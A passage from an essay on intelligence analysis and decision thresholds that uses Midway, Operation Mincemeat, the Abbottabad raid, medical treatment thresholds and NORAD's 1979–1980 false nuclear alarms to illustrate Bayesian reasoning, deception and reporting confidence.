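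The dispute over AF remained. A shorter account by the U.S. Department of Defense describes the identification with Midway as an educated guess that Nimitz could not rely on. In Parker's *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*, Donald Showers, then a young ensign in the Hawaii centre, recalls that Joseph Rochefort, who ran the centre, asked Jasper Holmes how they might confirm what AF was. Holmes knew about Midway's water supply from his time at the University of Hawaii, and knew that an undersea cable still linked the island to Oahu. He proposed using the cable to order the garrison to report by radio, in plain language, that its equipment for making fresh water had broken down. Another codebreaker, Joseph Finnegan, predicted that the Japanese on Wake Island would overhear the report and pass it to Tokyo.

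The garrison sent the message on about 19 May. On 22 May the Melbourne centre published a translation of a Japanese intelligence report that the air unit at AF had only enough water for two weeks. Parker had written in *A Priceless Advantage* that no direct evidence of the trick existed, because he couldn't find the order in the fleet's files. Showers read this and wrote to him. Our knowledge of who proposed what therefore rests on memories recorded decades later, but the Japanese report survives.

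The probe took little effort and was well disguised. The Japanese had no reason to suspect that a complaint about water was a test of their code, and they replied over a channel they believed was secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report of AF's water shortage had a probability of 0.5 if AF was Midway, since the Japanese might miss the message or the Americans might fail to read the reply. If AF was somewhere else, the probability might be 0.001, so the report would be 500 times as likely if AF was Midway. Silence would have been about half as likely if AF was Midway as if it was somewhere else. That is weak evidence against Midway, so only a report of the shortage could have settled the question.

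The success of the water ruse showed only where AF was, not whether an attack was coming. If the Japanese had known their code was being read and had been planting false messages about an attack on AF, they could have relayed the water report too. Nimitz still believed in the attack because of the scale of the traffic and the codebreakers' record.

Nimitz committed all three of his available carriers. On 16 May he ordered the *Enterprise* and *Hornet* back from the South Pacific, and the damaged *Yorktown* spent only three days at Pearl Harbor before sailing again. On 25 May the codebreakers solved the cipher that the Japanese used for dates and predicted an attack on Midway on 4 June. Nimitz accepted that date over objections from his own staff. By the morning of the battle he had 3 carriers and 22 escorts at sea. The carriers had 234 aircraft, and Midway had another 110. The 4 Japanese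 carriers had 229.

If the traffic had been bait for a strike on Oahu, the carriers would have been in the wrong place. Nimitz limited that risk without trying to cover every possibility equally. He put Hawaii on alert for an invasion and posted ships at French Frigate Shoals, where Japanese seaplanes would have had to refuel to raid Oahu. He assigned a separate force to defend Alaska. He also ordered his carrier commanders not to expose their ships to a superior force unless they could expect to inflict more damage than they suffered.

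Meanwhile submarines and patrol planes searched for the fleet that the codebreakers had predicted. On 3 June a plane sighted Japanese ships 700 miles from Midway, and at dawn the next day another found two of the carriers. Nimitz now had direct evidence, but he could act on it only because he had already moved his own carriers into position. The Americans sank all four Japanese carriers and lost the *Yorktown*.

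### Operation Mincemeat, 1943

A year later the British planted evidence to mislead the Germans about where the Allies would land after their victory in North Africa. Sicily was the obvious target. Ewen Montagu of naval intelligence and Charles Cholmondeley of the Air Ministry dressed a dead man as a Royal Marines courier, "Major William Martin", and chained a briefcase of false papers to him. A submarine released the body off Huelva, in southern Spain, on 30 April 1943. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* recounts that the planners counted on Spanish officials to let German agents see the papers, but repeatedly doubted whether the scheme would work.

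The most important paper was a personal letter from one British general, Sir Archibald Nye, to another, Sir Harold Alexander. Nye wrote as if the Allies planned to land in Greece and in the western Mediterranean, and would pretend to target Sicily to hide the western landing. A second letter included a clumsy joke about sardines to suggest Sardinia as the target there.

The planners prepared for the checks they expected. *The 'Man Who Never Was'* (Zabecki, 2023) describes how they filled Martin's pockets with bills, love letters and theatre tickets whose dates agreed. Sir Bernard Spilsbury, a leading pathologist, assured Montagu that only someone as experienced as himself could tell that the man had not died in a crash at sea, and that Spain had nobody like that. The Spanish post-mortem was quick and found nothing wrong. British officials frantically tried to recover the briefcase, and Andrews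 explains in an account for the History channel that they expected their alarm to make the papers look genuine. On 4 June The Times printed Martin's name in its casualty lists.

All of these signs would have appeared if Martin had been a real courier, and the British made sure they appeared even though he wasn't. Their likelihood ratios were therefore close to 1, no matter how many of them a German officer collected. The British had also invented an army in Egypt, with dummy tanks, false radio traffic and newly recruited Greek interpreters. This looked to the Germans like separate confirmation of a landing in Greece, although it came from the same source.

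A German analyst had another reason to be careful. The ratio reaches 1/d only if the sign is certain to appear when the claim is true, and real secret letters seldom wash ashore. The Past's *The corpse that fooled Hitler* describes one such accident, in which a British flying boat crashed off Cadiz in September 1942 with a courier carrying the date of the landings in North Africa. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance that such letters would reach the Germans by accident if the Allies really meant to land in Greece, and a 2 percent chance that the British would plant them if the Allies meant to land in Sicily. The ratio is then 0.5, and an analyst who had thought a Greek landing 20 percent likely should have lowered his estimate to 11 percent after reading letters that announced it.

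Lieutenant Colonel Alexis von Roenne, the German army's chief intelligence analyst, took the opposite view. On 11 May he called the form and contents of the letters, and the circumstances of their discovery, "absolutely convincing proof" that they were reliable. Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026), an extract from Ben Macintyre's history of the operation, lists how limited his evidence was: the account of the discovery was second-hand, no German had examined the body, and German officers had held the original letters for only an hour. Von Roenne carefully considered whether the British knew that the Germans had read the letters. He even proposed pretending to reinforce Sicily so that the British would not change their plans, but he dismissed the possibility that they had written the letters for him to find.

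Macintyre suggests that von Roenne, who loathed Hitler, may have recognised the fraud and knowingly vouched for it. This is conjecture, and Macintyre also describes other officers in the chain who wanted the letters to be real because their reputation or safety depended on it. Whichever explanation is right, the assessment Hitler received expressed no doubt. The British, in contrast, had a good test for tampering. When the Spanish returned the letters, apparently unopened, examiners in London put the paper under a microscope and found that someone had opened them.

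On 12 May Hitler ordered that measures for Sardinia and the Peloponnese should "take precedence over everything else". He sent an SS brigade to Sardinia and an armoured division from France to Greece, and told two more armoured divisions in Russia to prepare to follow. He was already worried about the Balkans, so the letters were not the only cause. On 10 July 160,000 Allied troops invaded Sicily, where most of the defences faced north, towards Sardinia.

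The British had taken a real risk. Zabecki points out that if the Germans had seen through the trick, they might have concluded that the Allies were going to invade Sicily. Learning that a sign was forged can be strong evidence against the claim it supports, since people have more reason to forge support for a falsehood than for a truth.

### Suspecting everything

The codebreakers who had predicted the attack on Midway also told Rear Admiral Robert Theobald, whom Nimitz put in charge of defending Alaska, the Japanese northern force's strength, timetable and plan of attack. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, he treated this as Japanese deception and left it out of his plans. When Nimitz warned him that the Japanese were probably heading for the western islands of Kiska and Attu, Theobald feared a trick to draw him west and stationed his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak.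 Japanese aircraft attacked Dutch Harbor on 3 June, the day the codebreakers had predicted, and Japanese troops occupied Kiska and Attu within the week.

Someone this suspicious can dismiss any evidence, because a vague report looks unreliable and a detailed one looks too good to be true. But even if Theobald had been certain that the Japanese would fake such messages whenever they had no plan to attack, the warnings should have left his estimate roughly unchanged, because d would have been 1 and the ratio about 1. To count them as evidence against an attack in the west, he had to think that the Americans were more likely to pick up such messages if they were fake than if they were real. That was hard to believe, because the codebreakers found the northern and southern plans in the same navy's traffic. If the Japanese knew that the Americans were reading that traffic and faked the northern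 plan, they were still giving away their real plan for Midway.

An analyst can guard against Theobald's mistake by writing down d, and what a deceiver would have to control to produce the evidence, before she sees it. If she raises d afterwards, she should be able to name something she has learned about the deceiver besides how convincing the evidence was.

In 1943 the Germans trusted a forgery that presented Sicily as the cover for another landing. They then expected to see preparations against Sicily whether or not the Allies meant to invade it. This raised their d for the claim "the Allies will land in Sicily" to perhaps 0.9, which limits the likelihood ratio to about 1.1. Von Roenne's superiors could therefore have watched the real invasion force assemble for two months without becoming much more worried about Sicily.

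## Giving the decision-maker a probability and a measure of confidence

An analyst who has estimated p and allowed for deception still has to report the result to a decision-maker who hasn't read the file. The decision-maker may hear a different number from every adviser and will want to know how much to rely on each number. In the spring of 2011, for example, President Barack Obama's advisers gave him estimates ranging from 30 to 95 percent for the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

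### Abbottabad, 2010–2011

The CIA found bin Laden's compound by looking for a courier. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director at the time of the raid, recalls in CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid* that a prisoner in North Africa named the man in 2002 as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti. Other prisoners said he was close to bin Laden, but two senior al-Qaeda prisoners denied it. One of them, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, said Abu Ahmed had never been a courier. Back in his cell, which the CIA had bugged, he told the other prisoners to say nothing about the courier. His warning made the denial look like an attempt to protect someone important.

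The CIA needed years to learn the real name and telephone number of the courier, Abu Ahmed. In August 2010 its officers told the director, Leon Panetta, that they had followed him to a large compound with walls 12 to 18 feet high. Another wall blocked the view from the third-floor terrace. Abu Ahmed and his brother had paid cash for the property, though neither had a job. The house had no telephone or internet connection, the children there didn't go to school, and the residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection.

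Obama heard this in September and told the CIA to find out who was inside. The agency tried several ways and learned only a little more. A third family lived in the compound and never left, and the number and ages of its members matched what analysts expected of bin Laden's family. The CIA also learned that Abu Ahmed still worked for al-Qaeda, which made it less likely that the house belonged to a drug dealer. By December the analysts were telling the president that there was a "high probability" that Abu Ahmed was sheltering bin Laden. But they had no direct evidence. They had watched a tall man, whom they nicknamed "the Pacer", walking behind the walls, but could not identify him.

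At a meeting in March 2011, advisers estimated the probability that bin Laden had been found. Friedman and Zeckhauser, drawing on published accounts, report that the leader of the CIA team hunting him said 95 percent and Morell said 60. Most people seemed to be at about 80, and a few were as low as 40 or 30. When Obama asked about the differences, Morell replied that everyone had the same intelligence but different experience. The counterterrorism officers trusted their methods because they had recently had a run of successes. Morell had worked on the CIA's assessment of Iraq's weapons, which had left him wary of circumstantial cases. He thought the evidence against Iraq had been "much stronger", according to Reason's *Osama Bin Laden Raid Launched Amidst Debate, Thin Evidence*. His experience was a reasonable argument for a lower starting estimate, although one failure is a small sample.

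Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

To check the CIA's work, its analysts had listed every other explanation that fitted the evidence, and the head of its counterterrorism centre had asked four trusted outsiders to read the file. The outsiders thought bin Laden was there but were less sure than the analysts. In late April another group, assembled by Michael Leiter of the National Counterterrorism Center, put the chance that he was there at 40 to 60 percent. Malvesti (2012), in *Policy Considerations in Combating Terrorism*, quotes an adviser who remembered "a deflation in the room", since people expected to become more certain as the decision approached. Admiral William McRaven, who was to command the raid, recalls in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* thinking the mission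 was off when he heard "40%".

Leiter supported the raid. He told Obama that even 40 percent was 38 points higher than the government's confidence in any location over the previous ten years. The comparison suggests that another chance as good might not come for a long time, though it doesn't make it any more likely that bin Laden was in the house. Leiter also doubted that the CIA would learn much more by continuing to watch the house.

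Panetta agreed that the CIA probably couldn't learn any more in the next few weeks. Waiting was also becoming more dangerous. McRaven wanted a dark night, and his modified helicopters flew poorly in hot air at Abbottabad's altitude. If he didn't go in the first half of May, he would have to wait about four months for cooler weather, and the secret might leak in the meantime.

On 28 April Obama asked everyone in the room for an opinion, including the staff in the back row. Vice President Joe Biden opposed the raid. Defense Secretary Robert Gates doubted the intelligence and favoured caution, but according to Perry's *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, he later changed his mind and supported it. Obama approved the raid the next morning. Two nights later Navy SEALs found bin Laden in the house and killed him.

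### Turning several estimates into one

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama's advisers should have given him a single number. Suppose an analyst finds estimates of 40 percent and 80 percent equally plausible. She is like someone drawing a marble from one of two urns, without knowing which is which, when one has 40 red marbles in a hundred and the other has 80. Her chance of drawing red is ½ × 40 + ½ × 80, or 60 percent. If she acts as though it were 50, she gives the lower estimate extra weight, even though she finds both equally plausible. If she finds the higher estimate twice as plausible, the answer is 67 percent. Either way, her range already implies a single number for any choice she has to make now.

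Many people resist this conclusion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that most people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture of the two. Someone who pays extra to bet on red from the known urn is treating red as less than 50% likely in the other. But she will usually pay extra to bet on black from the known urn too, and red and black can't both be less than 50% likely. Most decision theorists therefore regard the preference as a mistake, though some defend rules that use the whole range of possible probabilities.

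Adjusting a probability out of caution also confuses the person who receives it. Caution leads an analyst to lower the estimate when the decision is about a raid, but to raise it when a terrorist attack is suspected. A president who hears 50 percent can't tell whether the analyst believes that number or believes 65 percent and lowered it to avoid disappointing him. Fear of raiding the wrong house should affect how the president weighs the possible outcomes, not the probability he is given.

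The same averaging works for a group whose members have all seen the same evidence. The equally weighted average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is 69 percent, well above Obama's estimate of 50 percent. Under the invented payoffs for the compound, a raid breaks even at 60 percent, so it would be worth making at 69 percent but not at 50. Obama approved the real raid believing the chance was 50 percent, so he must have thought a failed raid less bad, or a missed chance worse, than those payoffs imply.

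Obama may not have meant 50 percent literally. People often say "fifty-fifty" when a question is complicated, whatever the evidence suggests. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite a study in which intelligence forecasts of 50 percent were especially inaccurate. A week after the raid, Obama called it "a 55/45 situation", according to The Washington Times.

Equal weights are only a starting point. Friedman and Zeckhauser would consider each adviser's prior assumptions, information and method. The team leader, who gave 95 percent, had spent a long time on the search and might have read the evidence too hopefully. They attribute the lowest figure, 40 percent, to a "Red Team" ordered to argue against the case, and would discount it for that reason. The weights make little difference here. Halving the weight of both figures leaves the average at 69 percent, while halving only the team leader's lowers it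 to 65 and halving only the Red Team's raises it to 73.

The case for discounting a Red Team's estimate depends on what the team was told to do. Malvesti describes Leiter's group as outsiders to the process who were there to provide a fresh analysis. Their estimates may deserve extra weight because they had no stake in having found bin Laden. Adding the middle of their range, 50 percent, as a fifth equal opinion would lower the average only from 69 to 65 percent, though their report made the commander think the raid was off.

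Friedman and Zeckhauser want the analysts to decide how much weight to give each estimate, perhaps by assigning one team member to judge how credible each is. Otherwise the president has to do it himself, although he has less time and may barely know the people advising him.

Averaging analysts' probabilities gives the wrong answer when they have seen different evidence. Suppose two analysts initially think there is a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the country has secretly imported large quantities of arms, and raises her estimate to 30 percent. The other learns that its air force has held large unannounced exercises, and raises his to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but each would raise their own estimate further after hearing what the other knows.

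Bayes' theorem shows how much higher. Odds of 1 to 19 have become 3 to 7 for the first analyst, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 8.1. The second analyst's odds have become 2 to 3, a ratio of about 12.7. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both when an attack is coming and when it isn't, the combined odds are:

1/19 × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4

This is a probability of about 84 percent. The true figure is probably lower, since a country that merely fears its neighbour might both buy arms and hold exercises. But a decision-maker who hears "30" and "40" can't work out the combined probability without asking what each estimate is based on. The analysts should share their evidence first, and average their estimates only if they still disagree. Morell's remark that everyone was looking at the same intelligence suggests that Obama's advisers had already shared their evidence.

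### Three kinds of confidence

A commander can't judge from a probability alone how well founded it is. American intelligence agencies add a rating of low, moderate or high confidence, but that rating combines factors such as the number of sources, the gaps in the evidence and the possibility of deception. Friedman and Zeckhauser replace the single confidence rating with three separate ones in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*.

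| Kind of confidence | What it describes | What it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | How far the estimate rests on evidence about this case and not on prior belief | Whether the decision-maker can justify the action |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How far informed people could differ about the estimate | Whether the action will seem legitimate, and which disagreements to examine |
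| Responsiveness | How far the estimate is likely to move if analysts gather more evidence in a stated time | Whether to act now or wait |

The reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion, and how much further study would change the estimate can vary separately. A doctor may say that a patient almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease because few people do, or because of a long series of tests, but only the tests give her reliable evidence about this patient. Climate scientists have reliable evidence from detailed simulations, but the range of opinion is still wide because different models give different results. Nobody has much evidence on whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, and opinions differ widely, but another month of study would hardly change the estimate.

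A probability of 0.7 has the same effect on an expected value calculation whether the evidence behind it is reliable or not. Reliability matters, however, to people who think a government shouldn't harm someone without evidence about that person. This is a common objection to racial profiling, and it applies even if the police have the probabilities right. The same concern applies to military force. President George W. Bush gave low confidence in the evidence for a Syrian weapons program as a reason not to bomb a reactor in 2007.

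Disagreement among informed people can make a decision look illegitimate, which is one reason most American criminal trials require a unanimous jury. Disagreement can also show the decision-maker what to ask, as it did when Obama heard estimates of 60 and 95 percent.

Responsiveness is the rating that matters for timing. An analyst might report, for example, that p is 70 percent and unlikely to leave the range from 60 to 80 within a month. Low responsiveness explains why Obama, who still thought the odds were about even in the spring of 2011, didn't wait for better ones before ordering the Abbottabad raid. Friedman and Zeckhauser think responsiveness decided the matter, and that it was the only major element of uncertainty that had changed since the autumn of 2010. Their account leaves out two other changes. By Morell's account, the CIA reached its "high probability" only late in the autumn,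 after learning about the third family and the courier's employer, and McRaven couldn't promise that the raid was feasible until the SEALs had rehearsed it in April.

### An experiment with national security officials

Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 people at the US National War College in August 2016 to find out whether officials respond to these distinctions. Most were mid-career American military officers. About a third were civilians from security agencies, and 12 percent were officers from other countries.

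Each official read about three proposals: a raid to rescue hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and restrictions on air travel in response to a reported plot. In the hostage case, intelligence suggested that rebels were holding five Americans in a rural compound. Soldiers raiding the compound would meet armed resistance, but if they waited, the rebels might move the hostages.

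The researchers randomly varied four details. The analysts put the chance that the hostages were there at either 60 or 75 percent. They had either little or a lot of reliable evidence, and they disagreed either minimally or significantly. They said either that further investigation could substantially change their assessment or that it would not. The officials then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether decision-makers should approve the proposal, whether they should gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public.

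The officials' average support was 4.9 for the hostage raid, 4.2 for the drone strike and 2.7 for the travel restrictions. The probability, the amount of disagreement and the responsiveness each had a statistically significant effect on support for action. The effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06, the chance of an effect at least that large if the wording made no difference). As the researchers had predicted, reliability mattered most to whether officials thought the action would be hard to defend publicly. Responsiveness affected the wish to gather more information at least twice as much as it affected any other answer.

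The range of opinion had an effect that the researchers hadn't expected. It also mattered most to the wish for more information, but only when the analysts had said that more information wouldn't help. The average ratings for gathering more information were:

| | Further study could change the estimate | Further study would not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Significant disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Minimal disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

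When the analysts largely agreed, learning that further study wouldn't help lowered officials' wish to wait by 0.88 points, about half a standard deviation. When the analysts disagreed, the drop was only 0.31 points, which could easily be chance. Friedman and Zeckhauser think it sensible for officials to ask first whether waiting would bring new information and, if not, to still hesitate while the experts disagree. But their argument about averaging gives no reason to wait for information that isn't coming. The hesitation makes more sense if the officials hoped the analysts would resolve their differences by talking, or wanted a consensus that would protect them from blame.

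In a second survey, the researchers asked 1,000 members of the public to forecast political events and rate their confidence in each of the three ways. Only 17 percent of forecasts received the same rating on all three, and the differences between ratings varied consistently with the question, so people without training could tell the three kinds of confidence apart. Neither survey tested whether the ratings were accurate or whether using them leads to better decisions. The War College officials also read clear one-line descriptions of each kind of confidence, which real analysts would first have to work out and agree on.

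### Words or numbers

Many analysts would still prefer not to give a number. In 1964 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates, proposed tying each phrase analysts used for likelihood to a range of odds. The opponents he called "poets" thought that giving a number meant claiming a precision nobody had, and that writers on speculative subjects could convey only a general sense of the odds. The agencies later compromised. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint estimates for the American agencies, used a scale of seven terms from "remote" to "almost certainly". Under guidelines issued in 2015 and 2017, analysts were still supposed to express likelihood in words and state their confidence separately.

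The numbers Obama received about Abbottabad in March revealed a disagreement that already existed. The phrase he received in December, "high probability," could have covered both the team leader's 95 percent and perhaps Morell's 60. The case still seems to give some support to the poets, who prefer words to numbers, because the numbers confused Obama and he had made no reported complaint about the phrase. A busy president may also take "69 percent" for a measurement.

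Words also lose information at the low end of the scale. If "remote" means anything from 0 to 10 percent, with every value equally likely, a reader should take it as 5 percent. An analyst who calls the chance of a nuclear attack in the coming year "remote" may mean one in a thousand or one in a million, and a government would prepare very differently for each.

Confidence levels can be just as unclear. In the 2002 joint estimate on Iraq, analysts expressed "high confidence" that the country was continuing its weapons programs. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant either that the claim was 90 percent likely or that most analysts agreed it was more likely than not, with a probability nearer 60 percent. Hardly anyone asked which meaning the analysts intended. Morell later wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were, rather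 than reaching the wrong conclusion.

Critics of numerical estimates also worry that analysts who know their estimates will be averaged will exaggerate to pull the average their way. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that no method prevents this, and suspect that the team leader's 95 percent may have been an attempt to persuade the president to act. They would give less weight to analysts caught exaggerating. Critics also worry that a single number hides the variety of things that could happen. The reply is that only probabilities should be averaged. If analysts think a country has either no nuclear weapons or ten, they should give the probability of each, because an average of five would describe neither.

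Friedman and Zeckhauser's later work raises the most serious objection to a single number. In their first article, they wanted the president to receive one probability and one statement of responsiveness. Their later paper treats the range of opinion as something a decision-maker should know, so analysts should report it beside the average. If the president had heard only "69 percent", he wouldn't have known to ask Morell about Iraq. For the invented compound, the analyst could tell the commander that p is 70 percent and that her colleagues' estimates run from 50 to 85, mainly because they disagree about how often circumstantial cases like this one turn out to be right. She could add that the evidence about the courier is good, that nobody has seen the target, and that another month of watching would probably leave p between 60 and 80.

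## Setting the probability at which to act

The commander has heard that p is 70 percent and will probably stay between 60 and 80. Whether that is high enough for a raid depends on the payoffs. Let B be the gain from acting if the claim is true, and C the loss from acting if it is false, both measured against not acting. Compared with holding back, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

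act if p > C / (B + C)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. For the raid, B is 100 and C is 150, so the threshold is 150 / 250, or 60 percent.

Measuring B against not acting lowers the threshold when doing nothing would cause harm. If the man would otherwise organise attacks worth −80, B is 180 and the threshold falls to 45 percent. The Herringbone threshold is calculated the same way. Firing on an enemy was better than holding fire by 2.2 + 11.7, so B was 13.9. With a C of 8.0, the threshold was 8.0 / 21.9, or about 37 percent.

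The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. Doubling both leaves the raid's threshold at 60 percent, doubling C alone raises it to 75, and doubling B alone lowers it to 43. A commander who can't say what a raid is worth in absolute terms can still find his threshold by asking how many raids on the wrong house he would accept for a given number of raids on the right one. If three successes would just make up for two failures, his threshold is 60 percent.

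### Where caution belongs

Fear of raiding the wrong house belongs in C, and an analyst who also lowers p because of it counts it twice. Suppose she believes p is 70 percent but reports 55 percent. That is below the commander's threshold of 60 percent, so he holds back and gives up a raid with an expected value of +25. If she always takes off 15 points, he will raid only when she believes p is at least 75 percent. That is the threshold for a C of 300, so she has in effect doubled his penalty for a failed raid without his knowledge.

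Her estimate may also go to other people with other decisions. An officer deciding whether to keep watching the house might do so at 10 percent, while a spokesman should want to be almost certain before announcing that the target has been found. An estimate that she has adjusted for the raid is wrong for both of them. (If her past estimates of 70 percent have come true only 55 percent of the time, she should report 55, but then she is correcting an error.)

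### A doctor's threshold

Doctors often have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the same formula for such cases, with B as the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and C as the harm of treating one who doesn't. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a textbook chapter on their method, notes that the threshold is one half only when B and C are equal. Many treatments do much more good to the sick than harm to the healthy, so doctors should often treat for a disease that the patient probably doesn't have. For antibiotics against pneumonia, the chapter suggests the threshold may be below 10 percent.

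Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, work through the case of a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. About 25 percent of patients with a clot die without treatment. Drugs that prevent clotting cut this to 7.5 percent on a cautious estimate, so B is 17.5 deaths prevented per hundred patients. The drugs can also cause life-threatening bleeding, in up to 5 percent of patients at high risk. Counting each of these bleeds as a death makes C equal to 5, and the threshold is:

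5 / (17.5 + 5) = 22 percent

Patients with clots can bleed too. If the death rates don't account for this bleeding, B should be 12.5 and the threshold 29 percent. In either case, the threshold would be far lower for patients at ordinary risk of bleeding.

Yet according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, most experts recommend the drugs only when the probability of a clot exceeds 95 percent. At that threshold, C is 19 times B, so treating a hundred patients by mistake would have to be as bad as about 330 deaths. That is more deaths than patients, so the experts would have to consider a serious bleed about 66 times as bad as a death from a clot. The researchers attribute the high threshold to regret. A doctor may feel worse about harming a patient with treatment than about failing to treat one, especially if another patient has recently bled badly. The formula can include that regret in C, but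 the patient would presumably consider a death from bleeding no worse than a death from a clot, and might object to giving the doctor's regret so much weight.

The option of further testing may explain part of the gap. According to the textbook chapter, many physicians would treat at a probability of 5 to 10 percent if the patient was allergic to the dye needed for the definitive test. When a test is available, Pauker and Kassirer's second article, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), replaces the single threshold with two and recommends testing when the probability falls between them. Choosing whether to test is part of deciding whether to wait.

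Doctors seem to respond to the ratio of benefit to harm. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of suspected clots and of leukaemia. In the clot cases, the probability of disease stayed at 50 percent while the benefits and harms of treatment varied. Fewer participants chose to treat when the threshold was higher. But a model that combined the formula with each participant's stated regret predicted their choices better than the formula alone, even though the researchers had told them what the formula recommended. The survey was small and the patients were imaginary, so it is weak evidence of how far regret moves the threshold for real patients.

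### Thresholds near zero and near one

Suppose an engineer sees water seeping through a dam above a town. If the dam is about to fail, evacuating the town would save 490 lives. If it isn't, the accidents, lost work and misery caused by evacuating would be as bad as losing 10 lives. Evacuation is therefore justified once the probability of failure reaches 10 / (10 + 490), or 2 percent. Ordering an evacuation at exactly 2 percent is reasonable, even though 49 out of 50 such orders will turn out to be unnecessary.

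But the payoffs may change over 49 false alarms. If half the residents learn to ignore the sirens, an evacuation saves only 245 lives, and the threshold rises to about 4 percent even if C doesn't change.

| Action | The claim | C / B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the town | The dam is about to fail | 0.02 | 2% |
| Give anti-clotting drugs | The patient has a clot | 0.29 | 22% |
| Fire on the aircraft | It is an enemy | 0.58 | 37% |
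| Raid the compound | The target is there | 1.5 | 60% |
| Launch nuclear weapons on warning | An attack is under way | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The payoffs for the evacuation, the raid and the launch are invented. The launch has a high threshold partly because C is a nuclear war started by mistake. B is also only the advantage of launching before the enemy's missiles land rather than after, since a country that waits may still be able to retaliate.

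Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, argues that the United States and Russia have no need to launch early, because much of either country's forces could survive even a massive attack. A government that expects the first missiles to kill its leaders will put B higher. Soviet leaders feared this in the 1980s and built a system called Perimeter. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) describes how a few officers in a deep bunker could use it to launch a retaliatory strike if, for example, they had lost contact with the leadership and nuclear weapons were exploding. Leaders who trust such a system lose less by waiting, but they then depend on the system and its officers not to act on a false alarm.

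### False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979–1983

Even very strong evidence of an attack can leave its probability far below a threshold such as 99.9 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a Soviet attack starting on a particular night are 1 to 100,000, and that a warning is 1,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times. After the warning, the odds are 1 to 100, so the chance of an attack is about 1 percent. To reach 99.9 percent, the officers on duty would need evidence that, taken together, is about 100 million times as likely during an attack as at other times.

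*How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* reports that between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about what their screens were showing. They held another 148 because the screens seemed to indicate a possible attack, and called a higher-level "threat assessment conference" five times. None of the warnings was real. An officer who knew only that record could hardly have put the chance of the next warning being real above one or two percent.

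On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow fed the live display. Wright (2015) emphasises in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the screens unmistakably showed an all-out attack. But test software is supposed to produce such a picture, so its realism did little to distinguish an attack from a test, and the officers needed evidence that didn't pass through the same computer.

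In a memo to President Jimmy Carter that accompanies *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that the satellites and radars were working normally and detected nothing, while the display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. If the sensors had only a 1 percent chance of missing a real attack of that size, the absence of any detection would lower the odds of an attack in the illustration from 1:100 to about 1:10,000.

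Brown told Carter in a memo that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. A later posting by the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown wrote the memo partly to reassure Carter, so it may make the episode look more orderly than it was. During the alert, ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without him aboard.

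In 1980 a faulty part in a NORAD computer began putting twos into messages that should have contained only zeroes. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the command had ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. A display at the Pentagon later showed 220 missiles that had already landed. Brown wrote to Carter in *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980) that the duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, because the satellites and radars showed nothing.

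Starting the engines may still have been right. Bombers that were ready to leave might escape destruction on the ground if the attack was real, and the crews could switch the engines off again if it wasn't. With a C that small, a 1 percent chance of an attack could be more than enough to justify starting the engines, though it would be far too low to justify a launch.

A step that officers can reverse still carries risks. When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and raise their own, a defense official would not rule it out. Brown worried that after repeated false alarms people would ignore a real one. Three days after the first alert, while NORAD was running the faulty computer again to find the error, the screens showed another 2,000 missiles and the bomber crews started their engines again. The command kept them on alert for 13 minutes after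 a conference had established that there was no attack. Pavel Podvig, who reconstructed the incidents on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), finds this hard to justify. By then everyone knew that the system was producing false messages, so its warnings had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Podvig concludes that keeping people in charge guarantees little if they follow procedures written on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute. On 3 June, officers had evidence from the sensors almost at once, yet they escalated the episode and took 32 minutes to end it.

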